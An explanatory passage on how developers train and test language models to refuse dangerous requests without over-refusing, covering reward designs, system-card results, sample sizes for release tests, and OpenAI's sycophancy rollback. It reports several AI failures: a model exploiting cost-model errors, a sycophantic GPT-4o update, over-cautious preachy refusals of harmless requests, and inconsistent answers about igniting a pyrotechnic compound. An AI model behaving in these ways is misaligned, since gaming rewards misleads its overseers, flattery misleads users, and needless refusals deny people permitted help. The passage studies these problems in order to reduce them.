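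*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF can't guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. Even with that guarantee, the harm scores could be wrong. In the third round, Dai and colleagues' cost model misclassified about one response in seven. A model can also learn to exploit such mistakes, as it did when Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations before training. Dai and colleagues collected new judgments every round and, from the second round, had researchers attack the model to find new failures.

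### Rewarding good refusals

Another approach, described in OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), replaces one overall judgment with small statements that a language model can check, such as that the response contains judgmental language or mentions a safety policy. Which statements should be true depends on whether the request calls for a firm refusal, a gentle one or full compliance. A developer can therefore make refusals less preachy without reducing how often the model refuses.

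OpenAI has since moved away from training models simply to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward the company used for safety-related prompts in GPT-5:

$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, is higher for responses that answer the request, explain a refusal well, or offer a safe alternative.

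Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request has helpfulness $h = 1$ and safety $s = 0$, while a refusal with useful alternatives has $h = 0.4$ and $s = 1$. Multiplying the scores gives the answer a reward of 0 and the refusal 0.4. A weighted sum of $0.7h + 0.3s$ would give them 0.70 and 0.58, so training would favour the dangerous answer. The product doesn't set a strict safety limit, though, because a borderline answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.6$ would score 0.54, more than the refusal.

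Using thumbs ratings for $h$ would undermine this reward. If users dislike every refusal, a correct refusal has $h = 0$ and receives no reward, the same as a dangerous answer, so training would not favour the refusal.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One had learned to refuse, and the other was trained with a new method. They generated four responses to each of about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT. The new method made the model safer on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on others. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the other version. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other in 30%.

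Developers can also use different rewards for harmless and dangerous prompts. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a helpfulness score with the score of an AI judge that discourages refusals. A fixed weighting of the two scores is less risky on these prompts, provided they really are harmless.

### Sending complaints to reviewers

OpenAI used complaints to find over-refusal in one of its recent models. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports that users had found the previous version too cautious and preachy. When someone asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, that version began with a long explanation of what it couldn't do. The new version started on the calculations and asked about the bow and arrow. OpenAI doesn't explain how it used the complaints in training.

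The company also tests models on de-identified conversations that users flagged for factual errors. On these, GPT-5.3 Instant made 22.5% fewer errors with web search than earlier models, and 9.6% fewer without it. In this test, the users' flags only determine which conversations are included.

A developer could treat complaints about refusals the same way. Reviewers would read the conversation without seeing the rating, decide whether the refusal was right, and supply the training label. They would also need to review a random sample of answers that drew no complaint, to catch cases where the model should have refused.

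Reviewing 2,000 cases at three minutes each would take 100 hours, and some cases would need a specialist. Reviewers would also have to read private conversations. If that isn't acceptable, they could judge new prompts on topics suggested by privacy-preserving summaries.

### Tests before release

Whichever role feedback plays, a developer needs separate tests for dangerous and harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for both across 16 policy areas and seven languages:

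| Model and setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude.ai system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 5 but handled fewer harmful ones safely. Adding the safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt made it refuse more harmless requests and handle more harmful ones safely. Anthropic found a similar trade-off with Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more.

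OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports both kinds of error. OpenAI runs its main safety tests without the finished product's additional safeguards. Otherwise, an external filter, like the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions, could hide that a model's own refusals had weakened.

Results by category can reveal losses that an average conceals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of responses that did not violate policy on deliberately difficult prompts:

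| Category | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Graphic violence | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Simple average of all eight categories | 91.6% | 90.5% |

The average fell by about one point, while the score for sexual content fell by six. OpenAI considers the drop for graphic violence statistically weak. The card gives no over-refusal rate and doesn't show whether the effort to reduce refusals caused the declines.

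To find out why refusals have weakened, a developer can train otherwise identical models without user feedback, with unprotected feedback and with privacy-protected feedback. If refusals weaken in both models that used feedback, the feedback or the reward is probably at fault. If they weaken only in the protected model, the privacy protection is the likely cause. The unprotected model must stay internal, and if its results influence the settings of the released model, the stated ε no longer covers everything the release reveals. The developer could avoid this problem by running the comparison on feedback from volunteers who agree to its unprotected use.

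The developer should also repeat private training with different random noise. Suppose five runs produce models that refuse 99%, 99%, 98%, 99% and 91% of requests about a rare poison. A developer who trained only once would probably miss the risk of a bad run, and testing that one model on more prompts wouldn't reveal it. But training five times on the same data at ε = 1, then releasing the best model, could bring the total privacy loss to ε = 5 by simple addition. Volunteers' data would again be useful for rehearsing these repeated runs.

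### How many prompts a test needs

A fall in correct refusals from 99% to 98% looks small, but it doubles the number of dangerous answers. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall that has really happened, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.99\times0.01 + 0.98\times0.02\big]}{(0.99-0.98)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

prompts. With the 1,200 prompts that make this difference equal to two standard errors, the test would miss the fall about half the time.

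Testing 16 policy areas at this precision would take about 37,000 dangerous prompts. If nothing had changed, the chance of a false alarm in at least one area would be 56%, assuming the tests were independent. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% would increase the number of prompts needed to about 4,250 per area.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where the new model fails on every prompt that the old one failed on and some others, about 800 prompts would be enough to detect a fall from 99% to 98%. Generating four responses to each prompt helps less than using four times as many prompts, because a model tends to respond similarly to the same prompt each time.

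The developer should decide beforehand how large a fall in the refusal rate is acceptable, and release the model only if a larger fall can be ruled out after allowing for the margin of error. This is necessary because a test can fail to detect a fall even when there has been one.

### OpenAI's release process since the GPT-4o rollback

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give expert testers' impressions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and explain known limitations when announcing updates. In an earlier statement, it said it would change how it used feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

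OpenAI reported its progress three months later in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had graded responses for sycophancy and used the grades as a training reward. The main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. The test was close to the training reward, so some improvement was to be expected. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These preliminary figures are better evidence that the training worked, but they don't show whether the new release checks would have stopped the April update.

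The promise to block a release only helps if someone notices the problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for conversations with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran them on the default model from August, which it had released before the tests existed, and on an October update that it had developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts:

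| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The figures show the share of responses that complied with policy. OpenAI built the tests around known failures, so the August model would have done much better in ordinary conversations. Even so, the company had no such measurements when it released that model.

A lower safety score also does not automatically block a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant despite its lower scores on self-harm and sexual content. It relied on safeguards outside the model for sexual content. An online experiment had found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the two results differed. That experiment was more relevant to safety than the A/B test of the April 2025 update because it examined the responses themselves, not just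 whether users liked them.

### When the experts are wrong

Expert labels and written rules can also be mistaken, and shielding them from user feedback may make over-refusal harder to correct. If the experts label every question about dangerous doses as harmful, a strict limit on the influence of feedback will make the model refuse a nurse who asks one, no matter how many users complain.

Yuan and colleagues explain that OpenAI's models formerly had to refuse any request that too closely resembled one for instructions for wrongdoing, even if the answer would have been harmless. Under the current policy, the decision depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so a model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms. The old approach could also allow harmful answers. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic compound, but refused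 to provide the same information when the request sounded slightly more suspicious.

Graders can be too strict as well. Much of Fable 5.1's lower score came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such responses strictly, and counted many as failures even though they discouraged drug use. A health worker trying to prevent infections might judge some of them differently. A model trained to satisfy that grader could stop giving useful safety advice.

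User feedback can show where rules like these need review. When one kind of refusal draws unusually many complaints, people who did not write the rule behind it can review that rule, considering any legitimate purposes users have explained. If the reviewers change the rule, the developer can relabel the affected examples and repeat the tests on both dangerous and harmless requests.

User feedback rarely exposes rules that allow too much. Developers need incident reports, deliberate attacks on the model and reviews of randomly chosen answers to find them.

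Privacy noise can hide an objection that only a few specialists raise. A toxicologist who notices an error in a rule about antidotes should therefore be able to send reviewers a signed explanation, which can justify changing the rule on its own if it is well argued.
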